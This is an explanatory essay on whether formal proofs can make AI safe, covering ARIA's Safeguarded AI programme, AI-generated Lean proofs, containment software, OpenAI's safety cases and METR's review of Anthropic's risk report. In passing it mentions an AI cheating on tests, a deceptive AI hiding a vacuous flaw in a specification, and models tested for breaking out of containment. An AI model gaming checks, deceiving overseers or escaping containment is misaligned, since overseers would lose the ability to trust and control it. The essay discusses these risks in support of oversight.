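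ARIA later also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

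ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, and it allowed the first round of physical projects to finish, so the changes don't show that the original method failed. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. But ARIA will not test guarantees for physical systems on the scale it had planned. Its choice of cybersecurity also fits the critics' argument, because software is much easier to describe exactly than a power grid or a human body.

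Ammann's plan addresses some of the objections. It includes comparing incoming measurements with the world model while a system is running. In the water-tank example, this check would raise an alarm if the level rose while the pump was off. The plan also treats as an open problem how an outsider can tell that a proof describes the system in front of them.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the expert labour that proofs required was a strong argument against relying on them. Specialists needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first patched bugs it had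 found.

AI can now also produce proofs far too long for people to check line by line. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms both this version and a 76,000-line version that followed five days after the first.

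People can accept this result without trusting Claude, because the checker examines every step. They only need to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem means what they think it means. For the same reason, Dalrymple expects it to be much harder for AI systems to cheat when they have to prove a program correct than when it only has to pass tests.

This doesn't mean that AI can now prove language models safe, because some of the four obstacles to such proofs don't shrink when proofs become easier to produce.

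**The specification.** Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, though no one has proved it. For software, "this program never reads outside its memory" is also precise. There is still no such statement for truthfulness or harmlessness. AI can suggest specifications, but a proof checker can't determine whether they express what people want. For example, "if an input has fewer than zero bytes, the program handles it safely" is true of every program, because no such input exists. A deceptive AI system could hide a similar flaw in a complicated specification. Ammann notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine these most carefully.

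Proofs that take little work to produce help a great deal when there are too many inputs to test. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude proved that certain single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V computer chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testers could never have tried all these inputs one by one, but the proof could cover them together because programs have a structure that a proof can follow.

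A network's learned weights may not have such a structure. Checking 100 ReLU neurons case by case can require up to $10^{30}$ cases. Even at one line per case, the proof would be nearly $10^{23}$ times as long as the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI would have to find a much shorter argument, and there may not be one. Most complexity theorists believe that some logical formulas are unsatisfiable but have no short proof of this. If they are right, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, because these formulas can be translated into networks.

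It is unclear whether trained language models have explanations short enough to allow short proofs about them. Gross and colleagues needed a detailed understanding of their small networks to shorten the proofs, and reaching it took a lot of human work. AI could do the same work on many more networks. If large networks have short explanations that nobody has had time to look for, AI should find some of them. But if the small errors in a network have no common structure, as Gross and colleagues suspect, the extra work won't help much.

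AI can also change the program or network it is trying to verify. When a bug prevents a proof, Claude can repair the code without making the program less useful. Similar changes to networks have so far made them perform worse. Somani's simplified version of GPT-2 predicted text slightly worse than an ordinary one, and image classifiers trained for verification tend to lose accuracy. For some tasks, AI could write an ordinary program with a proof, which developers could use instead of a network.

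Better provers can't determine how likely each input to a model is. Researchers have to measure that from how people use the model, which changes over time. Easier proofs only make it easier to avoid the problem by proving worst-case claims, which don't depend on those probabilities.

Proofs that take little work to produce therefore help most with the software around a language model. There is encouraging evidence that this software can withstand attack. Ammann recounts that in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

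### What developers rely on today

Developers currently justify their decisions about powerful models mainly with experiments and judgement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to test whether they could break out. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

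None of these measures requires a theorem about the model's weights. A safety case can combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, which makes it more practical than a complete proof. But its conclusion is only as reliable as that evidence and the assumptions that connect it. For example, if the strongest available models fail to break out of a system, that is useful evidence about current models, but it doesn't guarantee that a more capable model would fail too.

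An outside review shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

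METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that the public version of the review leaves out, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't see these examples and have to trust METR's judgement of them, whereas anyone with the files and a computer can check a Lean proof.

An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also has to be renewed for each more capable model. A proof that containment software blocks every unauthorised connection would hold however capable the model inside is. The proof would still depend on an accurate description of the hardware, and it wouldn't help if an employee connected the wrong cable. But it could replace one uncertain step in a safety case, and developers could then focus their experiments on the steps that nobody knows how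 to prove.
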